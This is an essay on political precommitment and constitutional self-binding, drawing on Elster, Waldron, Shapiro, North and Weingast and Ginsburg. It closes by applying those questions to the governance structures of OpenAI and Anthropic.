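Kis offers the most careful reply. He accepts both differences Waldron sees between constitutional constraints and Ulysses' precommitment: citizens disagree, and judges use their own judgment. He even assumes, as Waldron does, that everyone in politics cares about justice and the common good. He then tries to show that such people would still have reason to precommit themselves.

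Kis's main move is to replace cognitive asymmetry, the assumption of a lucid earlier self and a deluded later one, with what he calls epistemic asymmetry. One procedure may be more likely than another to reach correct decisions. A community that adopts the better one does not have to predict that anyone will go mad. It prevents the bad decisions that the worse procedure would have allowed, without listing them in advance. So Kis thinks choosing a procedure can count as precommitment after all.

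But people who disagree about decisions may also disagree about which procedure produces the right ones. Kis answers that we can judge a procedure partly by evidence that does not depend on its results, such as what its participants know and what they stand to gain.

He illustrates this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, each with the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. A small difference in how well voters are informed therefore determines whether a large electorate is very likely to be right or very likely to be wrong.

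Kis thinks this difference counts against deciding complex questions by popular vote, since ordinary voters have less reason than representatives to study those questions. Voters' errors need not cancel out. For example, taxpayers who see only some of what they pay tend to underestimate what public services cost. Voters may also misjudge the interests of people whose lives are remote from their own. Competition for votes gives representatives a reason to listen to groups they do not know.

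The same competition can lead a party to give way to a strategically important group of voters even when it believes they are mistaken about somebody's rights. The party may think in good faith that its rivals would do more harm if they won. Judges are free of this pressure because they do not have to win elections. One person with no political allies can bring a case before them and make them answer her arguments. Kis concludes that framers may have good reason to let courts review laws that affect equal treatment.

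The jury theorem supports courts less than this might suggest. If 435 legislators voted independently and each had a 55% chance of being right, a simple majority would be right about 98% of the time. For a court of nine to do equally well, each judge would need about an 80% chance. Real legislators follow their parties, so the calculation overstates their accuracy, but judges often vote in blocs too. The case for courts therefore depends on judges being much better placed to decide. Kis admits that this is an empirical question, and that answering it would need long comparisons across many countries.

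Kis has shown that the case for precommitment doesn't need a deluded later self. But his version replaces the lucid Ulysses with a reliable procedure, and a procedure can be reliable whoever imposed it. To keep the idea of self-government, he therefore requires that the community be able to control the body it has empowered, in this case by amending the constitution to overrule the court. Amendment should be difficult, but possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Without an amendment, a legislature can still pass a revised version of a rejected law and ask the judges to reconsider.

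Whether this is enough depends on how many votes an amendment requires. If it requires 67 out of 100, a majority of 66 can try to persuade the court for decades without being able to overrule it.

### Do elected legislatures fail the same test?

Kis also applies the objections to the institution Waldron prefers. Representatives are a tiny part of the citizenry, most citizens may disagree with them, and they do not take exact orders either. Suppose one party promises to adopt a policy unconditionally, and its rival promises to adopt it only on a certain condition. A voter who wants the policy chooses the first party, but once elected, its members sincerely change their minds and reject the policy altogether. Her vote has then made the policy less likely, even though officials counted it correctly.

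Waldron does not share Rousseau's conclusion that a people governed by representatives is not free, so he cannot hold that self-government always requires agents who obey exact orders.

Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, makes a similar point using American figures. Waldron had objected that judicial review denies every citizen a voice and a vote in the final decision. But Congress has 535 members, and more than 260 million Americans had no vote on its bills either. Aristotle considered elections aristocratic on roughly these grounds, since only members of an elite would win them.

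A defender of legislatures can answer that voters can remove their representatives but not American federal judges, who serve for life. Kis himself relies on this power of removal to explain why elected legislatures are compatible with self-government. His comparison therefore defeats the demand for exact orders, but citizens still have more control over legislatures than over federal courts.

Eisgruber tries to narrow that difference by distinguishing the people from the voters. He argues that a voter holds a kind of office with peculiar rules. She chooses among a few candidates, in secret and without giving reasons, and can be almost certain that her vote will not decide the election. Campaigners invite her to ask whether she is better off than four years ago, a question no lawyer could properly put to a jury. He thinks a legislature that depends on such voters may represent the people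 poorly on questions of justice. Federal judges, by contrast, have secure jobs and no further career to protect. Politicians choose them partly for their political views, so their opinions are seldom far from the mainstream. He compares them with the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which the country also shields from elections for the people's benefit.

The argument about voters can also support the opposite conclusion, because if one vote almost never changes the result, a voter gives up almost nothing by following her conscience against her own interests. Secure tenure may make judges disinterested, but the believer and the citizens who disagree about free speech can be disinterested too, so this doesn't answer Waldron's question of why one sincere view of justice should prevail over another.

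Eisgruber is more persuasive when he attacks the claim that majority rule is neutral. Waldron argues that majority rule respects people who disagree by giving each person's view equal weight. Eisgruber replies that this is only one disputed idea of respect, and that almost everyone rejects it as a complete account. If so, disagreement alone cannot show that legislatures should have the last word. But one can accept this and still reject the comparison with Ulysses, since that requires only the weaker claim that the framers' opinion gains no special right to prevail by coming first.

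### A constitution that grows

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow jokingly accepted the insult, calling himself an idiot in the subtitle of his reply, *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005). He finds considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor even where people disagree deeply about what their rights require. He argues that responsible citizens can know their judgment is fallible and welcome review by people in a better position to judge, without thinking of themselves as predators.

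In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review*, Waluchow (2006) rejects the picture of a constitution as one side's permanent victory. He argues that defenders and critics of bills of rights both mistake them for fixed points of agreement. He prefers the image of a living tree, which comes from a ruling, reported in 1930, that opened the Canadian Senate to women. On his account, judges develop a charter's meaning case by case, as they develop the common law, and the framers' intentions do not settle that meaning.

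This largely answers the complaint that the dead rule the living, but it worsens the difficulty about judgment. The more freely judges develop a charter, the less they resemble sailors under orders. *Waluchow's Living-Tree Constitutionalism*, a critical study, identifies deep disagreement about values as the problem his theory must overcome to answer Waldron. Judges who share no settled values with their opponents must still choose how the charter develops.

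Some of the arrangements Waluchow describes avoid much of the problem by giving judges less power. Canada's legislatures can override certain Charter rights for renewable five-year periods. In New Zealand, courts cannot strike down a statute for violating the Bill of Rights, and the attorney-general must warn parliament when a bill appears to violate it. These rules make a majority stop and explain itself, and then let it decide. They come close to the delay Waldron recommends, and they constrain the majority without strictly binding it.

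### Which Ulysses should the shipmates trust?

The essay in which Pelc puts this question to his students is adapted from his inaugural lecture at Oxford on 12 November 2025, on self-binding by people and governments. The University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, an abstract of the talk, lists printing money before an election, imposing tariffs to please lobbies, and stirring up a majority against minorities as temptations governments give in to. A shorter notice from the university, also titled *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture*, adds the question of when self-imposed constraints make people freer and when they become domination.

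The sailors can easily decide to keep Ulysses tied to the mast, because they know of Circe's warning and the wax in their ears blocks the Sirens' song. Once the ship is out of earshot, Ulysses will agree that they were right. In politics, the people who would restrain others are open to the same temptation, and each side says that the other has given in to it. A dispute about rights may never reach a point at which everyone is calm and agrees.

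Some of Pelc's examples are harder than others. A minister who prints money before an election would probably condemn an opponent for doing the same, so there is a fair case for treating her wish as a lapse. Tariffs are harder because some legislators vote for them to please a lobby, while others sincerely believe their country should protect its industries. A rule against tariffs may restrain the first group's weakness, but it defeats the second group in a disagreement about policy.

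Hostility to a minority is the hardest case for the comparison with Ulysses and his shipmates. The people who feel it may never come to regard it as a lapse, and waiting for them to do so could leave the minority unprotected for generations. A good reason to stop them is that they are treating other people unjustly, and that reason holds whether or not an earlier, wiser majority asked to be bound.

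## Whether framers can bind others without binding themselves

Seip thought that people in politics only ever try to bind others, and Elster came most of the way round to that view. Both treated binding oneself and binding others as alternatives. Scott Shapiro called this a false choice in his 2002 review of *Ulysses Unbound*, the main direct reply to Elster's retreat. (The review is called *Ulysses Rebound*, a title Rothwell's dissertation shares.)

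Shapiro's counterexample is the contract, in which each side binds the other by binding itself. Suppose a builder promises to finish a house by June and the owner promises to pay for it. The builder signs because he wants the owner to be obliged to pay him, and he can only get that by committing himself to build the house.

Sánchez-Cuenca had made a similar point in 1997, that people often commit themselves in order to commit others. When Hernán Cortés sank his boats in Mexico, he stopped his men from retreating, but he also lost his own way out. Although he wanted to fight anyway, that loss would have mattered a great deal if the campaign had gone badly.

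Elster's clearest examples of binding others are rules that required their makers to give up little or nothing, such as the French assembly's ban on the king's troops. The scope of Shapiro's reply therefore depends on how much of a constitution consists of bargains in which each side gave something up.

### The bargains of 1787

Shapiro's evidence comes from Philadelphia, where the delegates agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808 and that this clause could not be amended until then. Without it, Congress could have used its power over foreign commerce to end the trade at once. In return, the delegates of the Deep South dropped their demand for a two-thirds majority on shipping laws, which New England's merchants opposed. Both sides gave up something they might have used. A New England delegate who later sat in Congress could not vote to end the trade before 1808,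 and a South Carolinian could not block a shipping law with a third of the votes. Congress passed a ban in 1807 that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed, so the clause had probably restrained at least some of its members.

The heaviest burden, however, fell on the Africans whom traders shipped to the United States in those twenty years, who were not parties to the bargain. Two sides can each bind themselves and still agree on something that mainly harms a third. The comparison with a contract can hide this, because we tend to picture contracts that affect only the two people who make them.

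The three-fifths rule is harder to classify. Under it, Congress counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people, who could not vote, when allotting House seats and direct taxes among the states. Southern delegates wanted to count them all for seats, and many northern delegates wanted to count none. Each side accepted a formula it disliked and could not later change by an ordinary vote, so in that sense both bound themselves. But the rule mostly divided power between them and did not forbid either side from doing anything. The South was also supposed to pay higher taxes in return for its extra seats, but it seldom had to because Congress rarely levied direct taxes before the Civil War.

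The division of Congress into two chambers fits Shapiro's account best. The large states gave up representation by population in the Senate, and the small states gave up equal representation in the House. At first, the states that made this bargain were also the ones it disadvantaged. But the constitution forbids taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and, as Sánchez-Cuenca notes, this prohibition has no end date, unlike the protection of the slave trade. California, which joined the union in 1850 and so had no delegates at Philadelphia, now has the largest population of any state but the same number of senators as Wyoming. Virginia accepted a limit on itself in 1787, but most of the disadvantage now falls on states that did not exist then.

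These cases refute Seip's claim that nobody in politics binds himself. They count less against Elster's weaker claim that framers mostly bind others, because in two of the three bargains people with no say bore much of the burden, and in the third such people came to bear it later.

### Ropes and rights

Elster had also doubted that constitutions can bind anyone, since nothing outside a society can enforce its rules. Shapiro answered by distinguishing causal from normative precommitment. Causal precommitment, such as Ulysses' ropes or Cortés's sunken boats, changes what a person can do or the consequences of doing it. Normative precommitment changes what a person has a right to do. A woman who promises to lend her neighbour the car on Saturday can still drive off in it that day, perhaps without any bad consequences for herself, but she no longer has the right to.

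Constitutions often work in the second way, by taking away a right rather than an ability. An American president who has won two elections can campaign for a third term and might even win, but the constitution has taken away his right to be elected again. If Elster was looking for something that physically restrains people, as ropes do, he was not going to find it in a constitution. De Gaulle's referendum of 1962 shows that a constitution could not stop a determined president. But the jurists who said he had no right to call it were making a coherent objection, that the constitution still bound him while he was breaking it.

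This kind of precommitment falls outside the contrast between strict binding and constraint, because losing a right need not make an act impossible or even harder. It also helps explain why some political promises are worth so little. In 1985 Congress passed a law meant to balance the federal budget by 1991, with automatic cuts if spending ran too high. As Sánchez-Cuenca relates, the law exempted some crucial programmes from the cuts, Congress changed the schedule in 1987, and the deficit in 1991 was 265 billion dollars. Congress had made overspending only slightly harder, and since it kept the right to amend the law by an ordinary vote, it had hardly precommitted itself in the normative sense either. A constitutional amendment would at least have taken that right away.

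It might still have failed, since a lost right deters only people who care whether they have it.

### Why officials obey

Officials control the police, the army and the budget, so their obedience to a constitution needs explaining. Shapiro objected that explaining it by fear of punishment leads to a regress. Suppose a minister obeys because a judge could have him arrested. The police must then be willing to arrest a minister. If they are willing only because their superiors would dismiss them for refusing, we have to ask why the superiors would dismiss them. Eventually someone must enforce a rule for a reason other than fear of punishment.

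The same difficulty extends beyond punishment. *Parchment and Politics*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that comparing courts, federalism or the separation of powers to Ulysses' ropes explains little, because we must still explain why powerful people leave those institutions alone. Its examples include a popular president who accepts constitutional limits on a war that he and most of the country think vital.

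Shapiro did not think reputation could fill the gap. It gives politicians a reason to keep their word if they will need people's trust again. But that reason weakens as retirement approaches, and reputation can favor breaking the rule if a politician's supporters admire him for it. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, find a similar weakness in royal borrowing. A king who will need more loans should repay his present ones, but a king who may lose his throne in this year's war cares much less about future loans. Kings also broke their word when they found other lenders. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

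Shapiro answers that officials bind their wills by accepting rules. An official who has accepted a rule does not ask in each case whether obeying it would benefit her, and she no longer considers breaking it. This fairly describes much official life. Most judges who rule against their own party are probably not calculating what would happen to them otherwise.

This explanation is incomplete, though, because it leaves out why officials accept some rules and not others, and how acceptance survives a strong temptation. The French deputies of 1789 had accepted their own three-day rule but still dropped it within days. Elster could also reply that accepting a rule is one of the "decisions to decide" that he had refused to count as self-binding. Shapiro's side can partly answer this. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs the help of generals, clerks and tax collectors, and if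 they have accepted the rules, their acceptance is an outside obstacle for him. But their acceptance cannot protect a society if they all change their minds together.

If today's senators are bound because they have accepted the constitution, they have bound themselves, and the framers only wrote the text. The constitution would then still involve self-binding, but by the framers' successors rather than the framers. This view has some plausibility, since senators swear an oath to support the constitution, but it doesn't explain what the framers were trying to do in 1787.

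Another way to stop the regress is to find enforcers who have their own reasons to enforce. North and Weingast argue that a constitution must be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it. For instance, a member of parliament who has lent money to the state will vote to repay it without being threatened.

### Rulers who gain by being believed

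Holmes had explored a ruler's interest in restraint in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), through the work of the French jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin wrote his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* during the wars between Catholics and Huguenots. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*, he was convinced that only a prince with absolute and indivisible power could restore peace. Yet he urged many restraints on this prince, which Holmes read as ways of making him stronger. On this reading, a king who leaves the coinage alone and does not seize property finds his subjects readier to lend to him and obey him. He accepts limits to gain power rather than to guard against his own later weakness.

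Absolute power also makes it hard for a king to give such assurances. Law (2005), in *The Paradox of Omnipotence*, borrows Holmes's phrase "self-destruction taboo" for rules that prevent a government from disabling itself. A government under such a rule can always undo its earlier acts, including its promises. Law adds that the opposite danger, a government that has bound itself too tightly and for too long, has received much less attention.

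Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, extended the argument from kings to elites and commented on Elster's change of mind. He agreed that the Ulysses comparison had failed, but for a different reason. Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he ordered them to tie him to the mast. A small political elite could have given such an order, but the farmers and villagers scattered along the Atlantic coast of America could not, because they had no agreed way to make decisions and no clear line between members and outsiders.

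Holmes grants that American creditors and their allies put in the clause protecting contracts to resist debtors, but he does not conclude that elites write constitutions mainly to keep the majority away from their property. A government also commits itself to repaying loans so that it can borrow cheaply. It resists the Sirens who call for tax relief and paper money partly "in a bid to become a Siren" who can charm money out of lenders. The powerful can therefore have good reason to make themselves predictable even when the less powerful are not pressing them to.

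This is self-binding with a clear motive, but the people who decide to honour a debt seldom pay most of it. A government that binds itself to repay in thirty years also commits taxpayers who may not have been born yet, which troubled Jefferson.

### England after 1688

The best-known case is England, where the early Stuart kings got much of their credit by threatening lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years and did not repay the loan until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on debts of more than a million pounds.

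The revolution of 1688 removed James II and brought in William III and Mary II on new terms. Parliament alone could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit spending. Kings could no longer dismiss judges at will. From the 1690s, Parliament assigned a particular tax to each new long-term loan to pay the interest. The lenders of 1694 became the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. North and Weingast collected these figures for what followed:

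| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on government loans at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 6 to 30%, on small short-term loans |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 8 to 14% |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1710 | 21.4 | 6.25% |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5% |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3% |

Government debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years, to about 40% of national income, mostly to pay for a war against France. The government then borrowed still more at lower interest rates. North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower, because the king could no longer change the terms of a loan on his own.

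On their account, Parliament's supporters forced these limits on the Crown, "often violently", which looks like Elster's case of one party binding another. But William accepted the throne on these terms and got money for his war that no earlier king could have borrowed. His side of the settlement therefore resembles Shapiro's contract, although the other party had just driven out one king and an earlier Parliament's supporters had beheaded another.

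It is less clear that Parliament bound itself. North and Weingast give several reasons why it did not take up the kings' bad habits. Only the Crown could propose spending, the judges were independent, the machinery that earlier kings had used to take property no longer existed, and the governing Whigs drew support from merchants who wanted to be left alone. These are good reasons to expect restraint, but Parliament kept its right to repudiate the debt. As Law puts it, the settlement moved the old problem from the Crown to Parliament, which could make or unmake any law and so could not legally bind itself. In 2005 he gave EU membership as an example of a commitment Parliament could not make permanent, and the United Kingdom left in 2020.

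Lenders after 1688 could trust Parliament mainly because people like themselves were represented in it. The taxes that secured the loans fell on imports, coal and other goods, and most of the people who bought those goods had no vote. So the propertied men in Parliament, who had restrained the king and lent to him, could pass much of the cost on to everyone else. This doesn't make the commitment less credible, but it is hardly an example of a people binding itself.

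Other historians doubt that the revolution made public credit safe so quickly. In a paper also called *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium on British debt, the extra interest lenders demand in case a borrower defaults, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. For much of the eighteenth century, rates rose and fell with wars and political instability. This is a serious objection, because a borrower can pay less interest without becoming safer if rates are falling for everyone. In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) reports another objection, that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688.

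Cox defends the revolution's importance but points to a different set of reforms. In an earlier article, *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility* (2011), he argued that the settlement worked mainly by holding the king's advisers to account, and only secondarily by holding the king to his promises. If he is right, ministers bore much of the new restraint, and the English case fits Elster's later view a little better. Nobody disputes that the state borrowed on a new scale, but it is uncertain how much of that borrowing lenders allowed because of the constitutional limits, and how quickly they came to rely on those limits.

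### Insurance against losing

Makers who don't know who will govern next can also bind themselves, even if they don't want anyone's trust. Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, asks why politicians would create courts that can strike down their own laws, and answers that the courts are a form of insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants a court where it can challenge the winners, and it accepts that the same court will constrain it if it wins.

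On his account, politicians will choose judicial review if the probability of losing, multiplied by the harm they expect from losing, is greater than the harm of having judges who may rule against them. He adds that a court costs little to run because it has few members, and that it can make a constitutional bargain possible by reducing what the losers stand to lose.

Ginsburg contrasts this with constitution-makers binding themselves. In his account, the makers want to restrain "future governments that they will not control", which is close to what Elster said. But a constitution cannot sensibly let the court overrule the government only when the other party is in office. The rule has to be general, so it restrains its makers whenever they win. By Elster's test of purpose this is not self-binding, since they would rather not be restricted themselves. Still, they knowingly voted to make some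 of their own later decisions harder.

General de Gaulle is an example of a framer who expected to govern. The constitutional council he created when he founded the Fifth Republic in 1958 could examine laws only before they took effect, and only at the request of a few high officials. In 1974 President Giscard d'Estaing, whose own party was small, also let minorities in parliament refer laws to the council. Ginsburg reads this change as insurance for a party that expected to need it. Opposition members of parliament have used the right frequently since then.

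### When a limit is worth its price

Epperly and Zeng, in the supplement to *The Demand for Insurance*, turn this reasoning into a formula. They consider a leader who may lose office and whose successors may then punish him. Let *l* be the probability that he loses office and *r* the chance of punishment afterwards if the courts are weak. An independent court reduces that chance to *kr*, where *k* is less than one. Staying in office is worth 1 to him, leaving unpunished is worth *u*, which lies between 0 and 1, and leaving to be punished is worth 0. The court costs him *c* in any case. He gains from creating it if

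*l* × *r* × (1 − *k*) × *u* > *c*

Suppose the leader would face a 50% chance of punishment under weak courts and a 10% chance under an independent court, so *r* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2. Suppose also that leaving safely is worth half as much as staying, and that the court costs 0.05. The left-hand side is then *l* × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2*l*, and the leader breaks even when *l* is 0.25.

| Probability of losing office | Value of the protection | Value minus cost | His choice | Chance that he governs under the limit |
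|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.19 | +0.14 | accept | 5% |
| 0.60 | 0.12 | +0.07 | accept | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.08 | +0.03 | accept | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | indifferent | 75% if he accepts |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.03 | refuse | none |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | −0.048 | refuse | none |

At 0.40, a purely selfish leader creates a court that will more likely than not restrain him, even though he has no doubts about his own judgment and no wish to be fair. If the court harms him only while he governs, which is perhaps more realistic, the break-even point falls to 0.20.

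Elster's later claim holds again at the bottom of the table. A leader with a 1% chance of losing office would give up 0.05 for protection worth 0.002, so he refuses. Any limits he does write will fall on other people. This helps to explain Bulgaria in 1991. Any one party there could lose an election, but ethnic Bulgarians had no reason to expect to become a minority, so they had nothing to insure against when they barred a Turkish party.

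His claim also fits the top row, for a different reason. A leader who is almost certain to lose is glad to create a strong court, but he is unlikely to govern under it, so in practice he is binding his successors. Insurance substantially limits the leader himself only in between, when he is worried enough to accept a strong court but still has a fair chance of winning. Hungary's Communists in 1989 were probably in this range, at least by their own optimistic estimate.

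### What the tests found

Ginsburg tested the theory on eighteen post-communist countries. He measured the leading party's strength by the gap between its share of seats and that of the next largest party, usually in the first election after the constitution. He compared this gap with the size of the constitutional court, the length of the judges' terms, and whether ordinary citizens or courts could bring cases before it. Courts should be stronger where the gap is wide if dominant parties create strong courts to reassure their rivals, and stronger where it is narrow if parties create them as insurance.

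All the results were in the direction the insurance theory predicts. A gap ten percentage points wider went with a court about one judge smaller. But only the results for court size and for an index combining size, judges' terms and access were statistically significant. Size is a poor measure of strength, since the American Supreme Court is powerful with only nine judges. Access should be a better one, but Hungary and Bulgaria had almost identical gaps, of 18 and 17 points, and only Hungary let citizens bring cases. Ginsburg admits that an election held after the constitution was written is an imperfect guide to what politicians expected while writing it.

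Ginsburg and Versteeg's *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (2014), a larger study, supports the general idea. They compared several explanations using data on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found that domestic electoral politics drove the adoption of constitutional review, and found no general support for explanations based on ideas, federalism or imitation of other countries.

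The original theory does not easily explain why such courts have spread beyond democracies. In 2002 Ginsburg wrote that "autocrats have no need for judicial review", but Ginsburg and Versteeg later reported in *Models of Constitutional Review* that nearly three-quarters of constitutions in force provide for it, including many in non-democracies. Davis (2025), in *The 'Case' for Independent Courts*, argues that autocrats also use courts as insurance. They can lose power without losing an election, and those at greater risk of losing it are more likely to tolerate or create independent courts, which may protect them from reprisals.

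How badly a leader would suffer after losing should matter as much as how likely he is to lose. Epperly and Zeng therefore multiply a measure of political competition by one based on the share of a country's earlier leaders who were imprisoned, exiled or killed by it after they left office. Courts in democracies tend to be more independent when this product is higher. But when they entered the two measures separately, both had negative effects in one version of the analysis, the opposite of what one would expect. They reject that version because it failed a statistical check, and they argue that the theory concerns only the product. That is defensible, but the finding then depends on how they combine the measures.

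A rival theory explains some of the same facts without treating courts as insurance. Boston and colleagues (2023) argue in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence* that courts become powerful by default where a legislature is too ineffective to make policy or check the judges. On this view, politicians have not chosen to bind anyone. A narrow gap between parties could mean that each fears losing, or that parliament is too divided to resist the court. The rival theory explains the power judges actually exercise better than it explains the size of a court or the length of judges' terms, since somebody had to write those into the constitution.

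Even makers who adopt limits as insurance against losing power may resist those limits once they have won. Italy's Christian Democrats supported a constitutional court in the assembly that wrote the 1948 constitution, when they could not be sure of governing, while the Communists and Socialists opposed it. The Christian Democrats won the first election by a wide margin and then delayed the laws and appointments the court needed. The left, now in opposition, began to push for the court, which did not begin work until 1956.

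## Whom the charters and share structures of AI companies bind

Elster thought societies generally lack an outside enforcer. Nobody outside Italy, for example, could make its Christian Democrats set up the constitutional court. Companies do have outside enforcers, since courts hold directors to a company's charter and a state attorney general can act against a charity whose directors misuse its assets. A company's founders can therefore bind themselves more securely than the framers of a constitution can, unless they keep the power to change the charter.

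Elster's examples were persons and states. This section applies his questions to AI companies, which neither he nor the lawyers and journalists quoted below did. The questions are who made a rule, whose conduct it restricts, and whether its makers expected it to restrict them too. People who buy shares choose to accept a company's rules, whereas most citizens are born under their constitution. The public, which OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to benefit, has not chosen to accept the companies' rules.

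### OpenAI without owners

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit can pay salaries, but it has no shareholders, so nobody can own it or collect its profits. The founders knowingly imposed this limit on themselves, since they announced that they wanted to do research free of financial obligations. That comes close to self-binding by Elster's test of purpose, although the nonprofit form may also have helped them recruit idealistic researchers.

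By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. Its board created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment but capped what investors could earn. OpenAI announced that March that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and that anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $1.5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit $500 million.

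The cap limited the returns of investors and of employees with a stake in the new company, including some founders. Investors accepted the cap when they signed, so it resembles Shapiro's contract. Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. In that case the public stood to gain most from the cap, through the nonprofit, but it was not a party to the contract and had no vote on whether to keep the cap.

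The nonprofit's directors also kept the power to dismiss the company's executives, including founders. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

### The board dismisses a founder

On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, so one OpenAI founder used the rule against another. Few of the constitutional limits in Elster's examples bound their makers so directly.

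Altman returned four days later. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Investors also pressed for his return, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left the board.

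The board had the right to dismiss Altman, so what Shapiro calls normative precommitment was still in place. But the directors could not run the company without its staff, who sided with Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares. North and Weingast would say that the arrangement was not self-enforcing, since the people whose cooperation it needed had an incentive to undo it.

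Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety, but Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust instead. The crisis showed that the board could not get rid of a founder, but if the review is right, it did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous project.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that such boards can defeat their own purpose. Their precedent, according to Gioino, is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it agreed to a self-perpetuating board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Counterboycotts, lawsuits and divestment by American states followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors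 and gave the licensee the right to sell there permanently, and it later spun off its ice cream business. The promise that Unilever's managers made in 2000 burdened their successors far more than it burdened them.

Fried says that OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, while several leading researchers and the directors who cared most about safety left. This is a fair description, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would have been safer if the directors had done nothing. With only two such cases, it is also hard to tell whether the fault lay in the structure or in how people used it.

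### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's leaders then tried to loosen the nonprofit's control. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that earlier proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little say over the business. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charitable assets and could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to object once OpenAI accepted their conditions.

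In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares. The nonprofit's board had capped investors' profits, but later directors removed the caps with the investors' agreement and gave them ordinary stock.

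California's memorandum with OpenAI confirms that the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security.

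These rules restrict OpenAI's executives, investors and directors, but they came largely from outside the company. OpenAI had more choice than occupied Japan, because it could have refused the conditions and kept its old structure. The closest parallel is probably Bulgaria in 1991 under pressure from the Council of Europe, since OpenAI's directors also accepted limits they had not sought, in return for something they wanted.

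Fried doubts that the directors are any more constrained than they were in 2023. He told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board, and points out that nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. Replacing the company's directors would require most of the Foundation's directors to vote themselves out. Boards that overlap this much hardly meet Elster's requirement of an outside mechanism.

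The few exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both sit only on the Foundation's board, which Christiano joined in September 2026, though he also observes the company's board without a vote. Under OpenAI's procedures, Altman or someone he designates still decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so their committee and board have to step in if they disagree. Aprill thinks the settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, but she warns that directors who serve on both boards may find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

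OpenAI cannot drop the conditions on its own. But if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, Fried would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the conditions. Both attorneys general are elected, so their successors will decide how firmly to enforce the agreement.

In 2024 Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original arrangement, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the purpose for which he and they had founded it together. He had given OpenAI money, left its board in 2018 and later started a competing AI company. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them. A federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. American law leaves it mainly to attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose, and in this case they had already settled.

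### Anthropic's investors

Fried observes that after 2015 nobody at OpenAI was free to choose the best structure, because each change had to fit the nonprofit that already existed. Anthropic's founders, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, could start afresh in 2021. They set the company up as a public benefit corporation and began planning a body of outsiders who would choose some of its directors.

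Before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, it reorganised its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed on 26 October to offer them to the public, describes five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
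| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

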